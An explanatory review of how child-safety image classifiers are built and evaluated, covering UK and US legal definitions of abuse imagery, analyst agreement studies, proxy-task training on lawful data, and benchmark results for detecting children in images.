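# Do child-safety image classifiers recognise abuse or only its usual cues?

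## What the classifiers are meant to recognise

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery that depicts the sexual abuse of a person under 18. The term covers photographs, video and, where the law includes them, AI-generated images. Statutes often use older names, such as "indecent" photographs of children in English law and "child pornography" in US federal law. Police forces, online platforms and child-protection charities use software to find the material, since one suspect may hold thousands to millions of illegal images. Some of this software consists of image classifiers, which are programs trained on example images to score how likely a new image is to belong to a category.

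Few developers may lawfully hold CSAM, so most of these classifiers are built from lawful images and related tasks. They may therefore respond to things that commonly appear alongside abuse rather than to abuse itself. Determining whether they do requires a definition of CSAM, which is a legal category with inconsistent boundaries.

### Known images and new ones

Hash matching finds images that somebody has already identified. Software computes a compact fingerprint (a hash) of each file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. British police keep their list in the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID). According to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance to prosecutors, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, once three separate police forces have given an image the same grade, CAID stores it as "trusted", and later investigations reuse the grade without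 anyone having to look at the picture again. Officers assess what an image shows when they grade it. The search only compares fingerprints, so it misses new images that are not yet on the list.

Classifiers are meant for the files that hash matching does not identify. Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) describe in *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* how British police first screen a seized device by hash, after which analysts go through every unknown file by hand. A classifier can put the files most likely to show abuse first, which saves time and spares analysts some of the viewing. A wrong hash match usually comes from a wrong entry on the hash list, whereas a classifier can be wrong about the content of a picture that no analyst has reviewed.

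### Measuring a detector

Three rates describe how well a detector sorts images. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of images in the category that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of images outside the category that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the category. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of all images that belong to the category, then

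precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Precision depends heavily on *p*. A bicycle detector might scan 100,000 photographs, 100 of which show a bicycle. At a detection rate of 90%, it flags 90 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so its precision is 90 in 1,089, or about 8%. If a tenth of the photographs showed bicycles, the same detector's precision would be about 91%. A company that scans ordinary uploads and a police unit that searches a suspect's laptop could therefore get very different results from the same program, and a precision figure means little unless the tester also states how common the category was in the test set.

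None of these rates shows what the detector responds to. Bicycles are usually on or near roads, so a road is a *cue*, meaning a feature of an image or its surroundings that often accompanies the category. If 95 of the 100 bicycle pictures include a road and only 1% of the other pictures do, a program that reacts only to roads will have a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Those rates are better than those of the detector in the previous paragraph, yet the program will miss every bicycle in a hallway. *Concept fidelity* is the degree to which a detector responds to the intended category and not to features that usually accompany it. The road program has no concept fidelity, but a test set with the usual mix of roads and bicycles would not reveal that.

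### One category, two judgements

An image is CSAM only if the person shown is under 18 and the content is sexual in the legal sense. A family photograph of a child at the beach meets only the first condition, and lawful adult pornography meets only the second. A detector has to separate CSAM from both kinds of image, each of which is far more common in ordinary collections than CSAM is.

Having to judge both age and content correctly can also lower accuracy. If a program judges age correctly for 90% of the images in the category and content correctly for 90%, it gets both right for between 80% and 90% of them, depending on how many of its mistakes fall on the same images.

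### England and Wales

Prosecutors in England and Wales work with three classes of image: photographs, "pseudo-photographs" and "prohibited images". Together, the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 make it an offence to take, make, distribute or possess an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. The court applies an objective standard to decide whether a picture is indecent, and takes the child's age into account. The CPS notes that the circumstances in which someone took the picture and their motive are irrelevant, because the photograph itself must be indecent. This legal test suits a classifier well, since the evidence is in the picture.

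A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The CPS advises prosecutors to charge an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed. Realistic AI-generated images count as pseudo-photographs, and the offences and penalties are the same whether a camera or a computer produced the picture.

The age condition, though, differs between photographs and pseudo-photographs. A photograph shows a real person, whose date of birth is not in the pixels. The jury decides as a matter of fact whether that person was under 18, and the courts do not admit expert evidence on the point. A pseudo-photograph may not show a real person at all. The 1978 Act treats it as showing a child if the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, even if some of the physical characteristics are an adult's. A program that estimates how old somebody looks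 therefore addresses the legal definition directly for pseudo-photographs, but only indirectly for photographs.

Drawings, cartoons and computer images that nobody would take for photographs come under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, real or imaginary. To be prohibited, an image must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. It must also show content listed in the statute and be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, advises professionals that such material made with AI is illegal in the UK whether or not it looks real, and cites section 62 for images that do not look real.

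Which offence applies still depends on how realistic the image is. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* describes an investigation where the AI-made images looked like cartoons, so they did not meet the CPS description of high-quality images that can pass as photographs. The investigators therefore looked to the law on prohibited images, which has more conditions.

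Context matters here too, because an identical frame can be lawful in one file and prohibited in another. Where an image forms part of a series, a court must consider the series when it decides whether the image is pornographic, and an image that would count as pornographic alone may not count as part of a story. According to the explanatory notes to the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, the offence does not extend to a recording of a film that the British Board of Film Classification has passed. This exclusion does not apply to a clip or a single frame if the only reasonable assumption is that somebody extracted it for sexual arousal.

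### The United States

The US Congress banned "virtual child pornography" in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck down that part of the statute on free-speech grounds in 2002. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the justices found that such images were neither obscene nor child pornography as earlier decisions had defined it. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) review the resulting law in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT. They write that the First Amendment protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child.

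Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which tied the ban on synthetic material to obscenity. The federal definition of child pornography, as published on the US government's site govinfo, also still includes any computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor. That wording is in tension with *Ashcroft* when no real child exists, and at least some recent prosecutions have relied on the obscenity provision.

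Obscenity has its own test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Miller v. California* in 1973. A court asks whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex; whether the work depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and whether the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues observe that these criteria require a judgement about context, which nobody can make from an image alone. The image doesn't show what a community's standards are, and the work as a whole may be a book or film from which the classifier receives a single image.

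The legal status of an image can also depend on where its owner keeps it, which the picture does not show. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (August 2026), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government could not prosecute the defendant for possessing obscene, wholly virtual material in his own home. The court followed a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscenity. It left in place the charges of producing the material, distributing it and sending it to a minor. The 1969 protection does not extend to material that depicts actual children, which the government may prohibit even in the home. In the states under that court, two indistinguishable images may therefore differ in legal status because only one depicts a real child.

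The judges expressed concern about where the precedents draw the line and said that only the Supreme Court could move it. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) urges the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The law treats receiving the material differently from keeping it at home. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene images, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect them whether the children are real or fictional.

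A program whose only input is a picture cannot settle questions like these. It can flag pictures based on their visible content and leave the legal test to a person. The developer therefore has to choose a visual working definition, which in some places will be wider or narrower than the law.

### How far trained analysts agree

Because a person makes the final decision, it matters how consistently people apply the definition. Kloess and colleagues tested this with five digital forensics analysts from a specialist unit in a British police force, who had three and a half to twelve years of experience. The head of the unit selected 100 files from closed cases that had ended in conviction, aiming to cover a range of ages and severity. Each analyst, working alone, recorded whether a child was present, estimated the child's age and assigned one of the three severity categories that British courts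 use in sentencing. The researchers then interviewed all five about 24 of the images. One file had missing data, so the statistics cover 99.

The analysts agreed only moderately on age. The intraclass correlation, a coefficient that reaches 1 when raters give identical numbers, was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.75). It rose to 0.73 on a version that disregards consistent differences between raters, such as one always estimating higher than another. For a typical image, the highest and lowest of the five estimates were between four and five years apart. The analysts' average estimates over the whole set ranged from about 4 years to nearly 8. Part of this spread may arise because the analysts' daily work is to decide whether a person is under 18, which doesn't require them to estimate an age.

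The analysts agreed much more closely on severity. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would give, was 0.91. With the three categories about equally common, that corresponds to two analysts choosing the same category for roughly 94% of the images.

Every file came from a case with a conviction, so the analysts were mostly sorting clearly illegal images by degree. The 0.91 is therefore not the reliability of the judgement that a classifier has to make. The set also didn't test judgements around the age of 18, since none of the five analysts gave any image an estimate above 16. Kloess and colleagues ask for future studies to include lawful adult pornography and more borderline material.

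An earlier study from the same research group, published in 2019, more directly tests whether people agree on which images belong in the category. Five law enforcement staff worked in pairs, with each pair judging whether between 1,212 and 2,233 images showed a child and whether they were indecent. Agreement within pairs ranged from 87% to 95%. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a pair that disagrees on 13% of images has an average error rate of at least 6.5%. These staff did not do this work every day, and specialists might do better. But expertise seems to have limits when it comes to judging age. In a 2009 experiment by Cattaneo and colleagues, medical experts were no better than laypeople at judging whether physically mature performers in lawful pornography were adults, and both groups did poorly.

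Kloess and colleagues drew three themes from the interviews: establishing the presence of a child, ambiguity of context, and coding within legal parameters. The first two correspond to the two halves of the legal category, and for both, the analysts described some images as clear and others as open to real doubt. They also used the surroundings in an image as evidence. The non-specialists in the 2019 study appeared to rely on surroundings more than the specialists did. This suggests that people use cues too, and perhaps rely on them less as they gain experience with the category.

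The theme of legal parameters covers what analysts do when in doubt, which affects the labels that developers and testers use as the correct answers. Analysts choose the lesser category or mark the image as "indicative" so that others will look at it again, because a jury would have to be sure and an analyst may have to defend the grade in court. An image that is probably illegal can therefore end up outside the confirmed set. If a classifier flags that image, the result counts as a false positive, although the classifier may well be right.

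Kloess and colleagues point out that confirmation by three independent reviewers makes a "ground truth" for this material hard to establish. A test set made up only of confirmed images will also tend to hold the clearer cases, because reviewers had to agree on each image. A detection rate measured on that set is therefore likely to overstate how well the detector performs when the age or the content is in doubt. In borderline cases, a score against such labels measures how often the program matches a cautious reviewer, which is useful to know but differs from how often it is right.

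## Why detectors are trained on substitute tasks

Developers usually build an image classifier by training a program on thousands of labelled examples. Because almost nobody is legally allowed to hold CSAM, most researchers train on lawful substitute tasks and save the real material for a final test. A detector built this way can learn only what the substitute tasks contain, so the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

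### Access to the real images

The police and some hotlines (organisations that take reports of illegal content from the public) are allowed to hold CSAM, so researchers have to work through them. The Brazilian Federal Police, for example, maintain the Region-based Annotated Child Pornography Dataset (RCPD) for testing classifiers. Its 2,138 images are a mix of CSAM, adult pornography and ordinary pictures. According to *CSA-Graphs* (Caetano, Laranjeira and colleagues, 2026), outside researchers send in a program, authorised staff run it on police computers, and only the results come back. The researchers never see the images, so they can't look at the ones their program got wrong and work out why.

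This arrangement allows testing, but training carries an extra risk because a model can retain traces of the images it learned from. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, cite research in which attackers recovered training examples from a trained model. They also write that the UK government prohibits training on CAID, the British police database, even when police staff do the work. Agencies that do train models on CSAM normally keep the models to themselves, so other researchers can't check or reuse them.

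Using real abuse images can also distress the people shown in them. Monash University's *Handle with care* reports on interviews and surveys with victims and survivors of child sexual abuse, many of whom appear in such material. They described continuing trauma from the way institutions keep and use it, including for research. In a collective statement, participants said that even lawful use "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". This objection applies to testing detectors as much as to training them. Coelho and colleagues ran their own experiments on police images only once, partly to spare the officers, and advise against asking police to label more images for research.

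Some groups have nonetheless trained on real abuse material. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, used images from the hotline of NASK, the Polish research institute where they work. Their programs ran on an isolated server, and the researchers saw only aggregate results and the legal images.

Restricted access also makes results hard to compare. Caetano and colleagues list 13 collections that contain real CSAM, most of which appear in only one study each. The main exception is RCPD, which appears in seven studies. Police specialists marked the apparent age and degree of nudity of each person in RCPD, but the dataset has no separate CSAM label. Researchers usually count an image as CSAM if it shows a child aged up to 13 together with nudity or sexual activity. The law is broader, since it protects everyone under 18 and does not always require nudity.

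### What counts as a proxy task

Coelho and colleagues call these substitutes *proxy tasks* and set two requirements for them. A proxy task should be a sub-task of recognising CSAM for which lawful data exist, such as estimating age. It should also reproduce the conditions under which police would use the program: few labelled examples, modest computers, minimal contact between the model and illegal images, and a distribution shift between public photographs and seized ones. Most earlier work ignored the second requirement. A model that needs a million labelled pictures and expensive hardware may score well on a public benchmark but be useless to a police unit that has neither.

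Researchers had worked this way for years before the term existed. Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Perception for Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, tabulate a dozen studies from 2010 to 2022, most of which deal with age, with nudity or pornography, or with both. Coelho and colleagues turn the practice into a protocol with five steps:

1. Researchers consult police and read studies of how investigators classify images, to learn which features matter and which data are scarce.
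2. They define the proxy task and choose lawful datasets and rules for scoring.
3. They run existing methods on the task to get a baseline.
4. They design a method that does better.
5. Police test the best version on real images, and the results inform the next round.

Only the last step exposes a program to CSAM. During the middle three, developers improve its score on a substitute task, and if they chose that task badly in the first step, they won't find out until the end. Coelho and colleagues worry that developers without a police partner will stop at the fourth step and treat a good proxy score as sufficient. A lawful dataset alone can't show how well such scores predict performance on real material.

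### Two estimates and a rule

The earliest tools, from around 2010, detected large areas of skin. They could find nudity but could not distinguish CSAM from lawful pornography, so researchers added a program to detect children. This combination is still the standard design, though neural networks have replaced the skin detectors.

First, a program finds and crops the faces in an image and estimates how old each person looks, or simply whether the person is a child. A second program scores the image for sexual content. A rule then combines the two results. In the scheme that Gutfeter and colleagues propose, an explicit image with a minor in it counts as CSAM, an explicit image with only adults counts as adult pornography, and everything else is neutral.

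The design is practical because lawful training data exist for each part, developers can replace one part without touching the other, and a reviewer can see which of the two led to a flag. However, the combined system can miss more images than either part would alone. Suppose a developer wants to find pictures of red bicycles and has one program for bicycles and another for the colour red. Each catches 90% of 1,000 pictures of red bicycles. If their errors are independent, the second program catches 90% of the 900 that the first caught, so the pair finds 810, or 81%.

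If some photographs are difficult for both programs, the misses overlap and the pair finds more. If the programs tend to fail on different pictures, it finds fewer, within the range of 80% to 90% given earlier. In general, if the detection rates are *a* and *b*, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two programs' successes on pictures in the category, the pair's detection rate is

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

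With both rates at 90%, this comes to 0.81 + 0.09*ρ*. The developer of a CSAM detector cannot measure *ρ* on lawful data. Ordinary photographs of children can test the first part and adult pornography can test the second, but no lawful picture belongs to both categories. So even if both parts are well tested, the performance of the whole detector remains uncertain until police run it on real images.

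Requiring both answers reduces false alarms, but less so for pictures that have one of the two features. In a collection of 100,000 photographs, 100 might show red bicycles, 5,000 bicycles in other colours, 10,000 other red things and 84,900 neither feature. If each program also wrongly flags 5% of the pictures that lack its feature, and errors are again independent, the pair finds 81 red bicycles and raises about 887 false alarms. Roughly 675 of those come from pictures with one of the two features, although such pictures make up 15% of the collection. For a CSAM detector, the equivalents are family photographs of children and lawful adult pornography, and a test set with few of either would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

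Even with better components, the rule would have another weakness, because both can be right about an image without having found the same thing. A blue bicycle leaning against a red door satisfies both programs, since each correctly finds what it looks for. In the CSAM pipeline, this looseness is partly deliberate, because the hotline's own categories include sexual activity between adults in the presence of a child. Still, the rule only approximates the legal category, even when both parts work perfectly.

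### Letting a model combine the answers

Newer systems replace the fixed rule with a small trained model. *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) uses seven existing models that cover six proxy tasks, including age, nudity, pose and type of scene. It keeps each model's internal numerical description of the image, which carries more information than a yes or no. If a picture shows several people, it uses the age description of the youngest. A final model learns from RCPD how much weight to give each description. This model is the smallest component and the only one that learns from illegal images, so only it needs restricted access.

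The best combination reached a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, the average of its detection rate and the share of other images it correctly left alone. It did better than a general-purpose image model that the researchers put through the same procedure. These are strong results for RCPD, but RCPD's definition of CSAM is based on apparent age and nudity, and the ensemble contains a model for each. The score shows that proxy tasks can reproduce that definition. It is much weaker evidence of how well the ensemble would detect abuse images of older teenagers or images whose illegality does not depend on nudity.

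The researchers also calculated SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. An analyst could use them to see whether a flag came mainly from the age model or from something less relevant. This helps to expose a dependence on cues but does not correct it.

### Adult-content classifiers and images of children

Adult-content classifiers were the obvious choice for the sexual-content part of the pipeline because large collections of lawful pornography were available to train them. Developers did not always test them on the material they were meant to detect. Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) examined one such classifier in *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*. The classifier was a module in a European police tool that combined the outputs of several programs into a score from 0 to 9. Most of the paper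 concerns processing speed. The accuracy test used 6,000 pictures, half of them adult pornography and none of them CSAM, and the classifier got about 74% right.

Other groups tested adult-content models on police collections, with mixed results. *Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2017 comparison in which a freely available model trained only on adult images scored over 87% on a Spanish collection. Caetano and colleagues report that the same model scored 77.5% on a Brazilian collection, where a model trained on real abuse material scored 85.5%. Part of the difference between the Spanish and Brazilian scores may come from the non-abuse images in each test set, since some are much easier to classify than others.

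Gutfeter and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by changing the training data while keeping the test images the same. They used 7,688 hotline images that specialists had labelled in detail, and the network had to classify each image only as sexually explicit or not, regardless of age. They trained it ten times, each time holding back about a fifth of the images for testing. Accuracy on the hotline images was 89.57% when the network was trained on other hotline images, and 70.99% when it was trained only on adult pornography and ordinary photographs.

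The second figure is worse than it looks, because about 64% of the hotline images are explicit and a program that called every image explicit would have scored 64%. Training on the lawful data beat that baseline by 7 percentage points, while training on the real data beat it by nearly 26. The researchers had already removed adult frames that did not meet their definition of explicit, so a simple mismatch of labels does not explain the gap. They suggest that the adult dataset differs in kind from the hotline's material, and that it contains many near-identical frames because it came from video. A better adult dataset might therefore narrow the gap somewhat.

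Training on real material also had a drawback in this comparison, as the network trained only on hotline images marked some harmless everyday photographs as explicit. The hotline collection contained few ordinary pictures, and the network had learned incidental features that did not matter within that collection. Training it first on a larger, more ordinary set of images removed these errors. A classifier can therefore learn cues even from genuine examples of the category if its training set has too few pictures that show the cue without the category.

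Laranjeira and colleagues (2026) question whether "pornography" is a suitable target. Annotators disagree about what it covers, and scholars of pornography argue that computer-vision researchers have built a biased idea of it into their datasets. Laranjeira and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a detector trained on adults found 91% of one type of body part in adult images but under 65% in images of children. Nudity is a more concrete target, but it does not match abuse material either. In the hotline images that Gutfeter and colleagues studied, more than 9% of the neutral pictures showed private parts, and over 12% of those in the most explicit category did not.

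Laranjeira and colleagues propose to describe where the people in a picture are, how their bodies are positioned and which parts are visible. For this, they labelled 1,985 lawful images, about half of them ordinary photographs of people of different ages and half adult pornography. A program that reports these physical facts leaves the judgement about sexual meaning to a later step, where a person can inspect it. The proposal is a foundation for future detectors, and the 2026 paper does not attempt to classify CSAM.

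### Surroundings as evidence

The legal definition includes age and sexual content, but usually not the place where somebody took the picture. Researchers have become interested in place anyway. Police analysts told Kloess and colleagues that surroundings help them with doubtful images, and public datasets contain millions of lawful photographs of rooms and other places. Valois, Macedo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging self-supervised learning for scene classification in child sexual abuse imagery* that a program that recognises scenes can sort abuse images without any training on sensitive material.

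The 2022 study *Seeing without Looking* aimed to describe RCPD, a collection of CSAM, without showing the images to anyone. A police officer ran existing programs over the collection to extract simple signals: estimated age, pornography scores, types of object and scene, brightness and basic file information. The researchers received only statistics for groups of images. They did not publish detailed numerical descriptions because somebody might use them to generate new abuse images.

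To measure how strongly a signal goes with the CSAM label, they used normalised pointwise mutual information. For a signal *x* and a category *y*, it is

ln[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] / −ln *P*(*y*).

The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if *y* is present whenever *x* is. In the earlier bicycle example, a road appeared in 95 of the 100 bicycle pictures and 999 of the 99,900 other pictures. If roads and bicycles were unrelated, about one of the bicycle pictures would contain a road. The two therefore occur together 87 times as often as expected by chance, and the measure is about 0.65.

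Laranjeira and colleagues found that several types of scene and object occurred with the CSAM label more often than chance would predict, and took this as support for using context to help sort images. But the collection was not balanced for context. Most of the CSAM images came from police seizures, and the test set also needed lawful pictures from elsewhere, so some of the association may reflect where the pictures came from. Some may also reflect the presence of children, since pictures of children tend to share surroundings whether or not they show abuse. The researchers acknowledge that at least one of the strongest associations could weaken if the collection had as many ordinary pictures of children as CSAM images.

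The analysis also found that the children in RCPD are mostly light-skinned, while the most frequently reported victims of sexual abuse in Brazil are black and brown girls. Overall accuracy could therefore be high even if a classifier performs poorly on some groups. Ernesto and colleagues trained an ensemble on the same collection, with perceived gender and skin tone among its inputs. Neither is part of the legal definition, but the ensemble could learn to treat them as evidence because of the imbalance in the data.

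#### The indoor-scene experiment

Coelho and colleagues tested their protocol on scenes, using a *few-shot* classifier. It is trained on lawful pictures to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same type of place get similar lists. After training, a user adds new categories by supplying a handful of labelled examples, and the program assigns each new image to the category whose examples it most resembles. The program can compare new images with examples of CSAM, but those examples do not alter the model.

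The researchers compared eleven published methods by training them on 268 types of place and testing them on eight other types of indoor scene, given five examples of each. The best model classified 73.5% of lawful test images correctly. A federal police agent then labelled 374 images from a police collection by type of room, and the model classified 63.4% correctly when its examples came from the same collection. When the examples were lawful photographs, its score fell to 43.4%. The second score gives each room type equal weight, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Guessing would have scored no more than about 17% either way. The drop suggests that the lawful photographs differ considerably from the police images, and police had already told the researchers that rooms in the public dataset look like pictures from a magazine.

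A model that can recognise rooms in police images may not be able to recognise CSAM by its rooms. To test this, the researchers gave the model five CSAM and five other images from RCPD as examples and had it classify the rest. It was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised most of the CSAM but often misclassified other images as CSAM, which the researchers think was probably because some lawful pictures contain nudity. If so, the model was not responding to scenes alone. It had first been trained on a general collection of photographs, and its numerical description of an image covers people as well as their surroundings. The 65.4% therefore does not show how well CSAM can be recognised from scenes alone.

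#### Graphs without images

Another approach replaces the picture with a structured description. In *Attention over scene graphs*, Barros, Caetano and colleagues (2025) classified images from *scene graphs*, which record objects and the relations between them. A photograph of a bicycle might become "bicycle, leaning on, wall" along with dozens of similar statements. Caetano and colleagues then produced scene graphs for the 1,630 images in RCPD that show people, 837 of which count as CSAM. They added pose graphs, which mark up to 17 points on each body, such as shoulders and knees, and the connections between them. They release both kinds of graph, without the images, to researchers who state their purpose and institution and accept a usage policy.

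To see how much information remained, they trained the same type of network on each kind of graph and then combined the two. They split the images into five parts and tested on each in turn.

| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene graphs | 74.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Pose graphs | 64.4% | 64.8% | 67.2% |
| Both | 75.3% | 76.4% | 75.0% |

Calling every image CSAM would have given an accuracy of 51%, so both kinds of graph clearly contain useful information. Adding pose to scene improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, or about 14 images. The detection rate rose by 2.5 points, or about 21 more CSAM images, but precision fell slightly. The two networks also made different mistakes. The scene network correctly classified 350 images that the pose network got wrong, and the reverse happened on 175.

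The scene graphs' vocabulary includes words for children and a relation for wearing clothes. These bear directly on apparent age and nudity, the two things that define CSAM in RCPD, so the 74.5% does not prove that surroundings reveal abuse. Testing graphs without those entries would show how much the surroundings contribute by themselves.

#### How much weight context deserves

Using context has advantages besides accuracy. Anyone can lawfully train a scene classifier, share it and let others check it. Researchers without a police partner can use graphs to work on data from real cases, which was previously almost impossible. Both methods also reduce the number of people who have to see the images. But a pose graph still records how a real victim's body appeared in an abuse image, and the survivors' objection to continued use may extend to it. Caetano and colleagues also acknowledge that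 somebody could misuse the graphs or models to search for abuse material.

Context is an imperfect cue because it can accompany abuse without being part of it. Like the road program, a detector that relies on typical surroundings will tend to miss abuse that takes place elsewhere. It will also tend to flag innocent pictures taken in similar places, and ordinary families take many such pictures.

One result from Gutfeter and colleagues suggests that detectors could work with less context. When they cut each image down to the areas containing people and classified only those, accuracy in identifying explicit content fell from 90.17% to 89.27%, or to 89.82% when specialists drew the outlines. The cut-outs still include some background, and the test leaves out age, but most of the information useful for judging explicitness evidently lies on or near the people. Surroundings seem better suited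 to grouping related images or deciding which ones an analyst should open first, where a misleading cue mostly wastes time, provided that someone still reviews the low-ranked images.

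## How reliably detectors recognise children

If a pipeline must detect both a child and sexual content before it flags an image, its detection rate cannot exceed that of its child detector. Researchers can measure child detection openly, on ordinary pictures.

### A test set that goes beyond faces

Most programs that detect children start by looking for faces, and report a child if the youngest estimated age is under 18. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* that public test sets contained only images with faces, so they could not be used to measure how often a program misses a child whose face it fails to find. The law does not exempt images without a visible face, and in some countries it also covers drawings and other fictional depictions.

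To fill this gap, they built the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset. They downloaded about 2.27 million captioned web pictures from a Google collection and removed those in which an object detector found no person. The detector also counts drawn figures, statues and body parts as people, so pictures of these stayed in. They then picked 10,000 of the remaining 951,217 pictures at random, and two of the researchers labelled every one.

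The annotators counted anyone who looked under 18 as a child and did not try to find out who the person was. They labelled an image "child" if they thought it more likely than not that it showed at least one child. Sculptures, paintings and cartoon characters counted, as did partly visible bodies and poor-quality images if the annotator could still identify a child.

The two annotators worked separately and then discussed their disagreements. After the discussion, they agreed that 1,675 images showed a child and 8,262 did not, and they excluded the other 63 from the tests. Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa) of about 0.98, which matches 63 disagreements in 10,000 images. The kappa therefore measures agreement after the discussion, and the annotators must have agreed less often before it.

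The researchers then tried three off-the-shelf detectors. A commercial program that estimates an age range for each face found 64.1% of the child images at a false positive rate of 5.1%. Its output counted as detecting a child if the lower end of any range was under 18. A language model that received only the captions found 45.9%, at a false positive rate of 3.3%. Flagging an image if either program did gave the best result, finding 75.3% at a false positive rate of 8.2%.

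The face-based program missed 35.9% of the child images. It found no face in 15.5% of the child images, and in the other 20.4% it found at least one face but estimated that everyone it found was 18 or over. Raising the age threshold could help only with the second group. At the highest possible threshold, the program detected 84.5% of the child images but also flagged 72.1% of the images without a child.

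### More than 20 methods on the same images

Some child-safety groups advise companies that build image generators to remove pictures of children from training data that also includes adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could find all of those pictures. They compared more than 20 methods, including face-based age estimators, an estimator that also uses the body, and word lists and language models applied to captions. They also tested image-language models, which take a picture and a question and return an answer. Here the question was whether the picture contained a child.

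The test images came from the Children in the Wild dataset and a collection of web pictures in which software had detected a face. The table gives the method with the highest detection rate for each type of input. Its last row shows how the method that did best on the first dataset performed on the second.

| Test images | Class of method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
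| Children in the Wild | Language model, caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Children in the Wild | Image-language model, image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Children in the Wild | Image-language model with caption, plus word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| Web pictures with a face | Language model, caption only | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| Web pictures with a face | Face-based age estimator, image only | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
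| Web pictures with a face | Face-based age estimator, plus language model on caption | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |
| Web pictures with a face | Image-language model with caption, plus word list | 87.3% | 18.1% | 39.6% |

An image-language model processes the whole picture and does not need to find a face first, which probably explains much of its advantage on the first dataset. Every picture in the second dataset had a detectable face, and the best face-based estimator found more of the children there than the image-language model, which found 80.2% from the image alone. The face-based estimators varied widely, and one found only 59.1% of the children.

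The image-language model had an unfair advantage on the first dataset because its developers had trained it partly on the Google collection, including 1,983 of the 10,000 test images. When Creţu and colleagues repeated the test without those images, detection rates changed by no more than two or three percentage points and the ranking stayed the same, so memorised pictures do not explain the result.

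The wording of the question also affected the results. Adding a definition of "child" lowered the image-only detection rate from 87.9% to 84.2% and the false positive rate from 10.9% to 7.7%. But after a similar change, the language model that judged captions detected more of the child images, 58.6% compared with 45.9% in the earlier study. A test result for such a model therefore applies only to the question used in the test. One variant did slightly better than the main model, with a detection rate of 90.0% and a false positive rate of 8.0%.

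### Why captions add both detections and errors

The combined methods flag an image if either of two programs does, so the pair's rate is the sum of the two separate rates minus the share of images that both programs flag. In the study by Kireev and colleagues, the caption program flagged 45.9% of the child images, the face program flagged 64.1%, and both flagged 34.7%, which gives 45.9 + 64.1 − 34.7 = 75.3% for the pair. Their false positive rates of 3.3% and 5.1% add up to 8.4%, and the pair's rate was 8.2%. The face program also found most of the children that the caption program found, but the two almost never made the same false alarm, so the combination kept nearly all the false alarms of both.

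Captions help because they can mention a child who is hard to see. But people write captions for many purposes, and many captions leave out children who are plainly in the picture. Others contain a word for children when no child is visible, such as "baby bump". The annotators had labelled the images without regard to the captions, so flagging such a picture counted as a false positive even if the program had interpreted the text correctly.

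Creţu and colleagues' best method also used a much cruder check, which searched captions for any of 556 words and phrases for children, even inside longer words. They give the example of "brat" in "celebration". The list also includes "son", which is part of "person". The makers of the Google collection had replaced names in captions with general terms, apparently including "person", so the match with "son" alone may account for many of the false alarms.

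Giving the image-language model the caption along with the picture raised its detection rate from 87.9% to 89.8% and its false positive rate from 10.9% to 13.0%. Adding the word list then raised these rates to 93.9% and 35.0%. The word list therefore accounted for about two thirds of the extra detections and more than nine tenths of the extra false positives.

A less extreme combination would suit most users better. One version used a language model instead of the word list to judge the captions, and it found 92.3% of the child images at a false positive rate of 14.6%. On this dataset, it found about 27 fewer child images than the word list version and raised nearly 1,700 fewer false alarms. The word list is better only if the detection rate is all that matters, which was nearly true for a team that wanted to remove every child from a training set.

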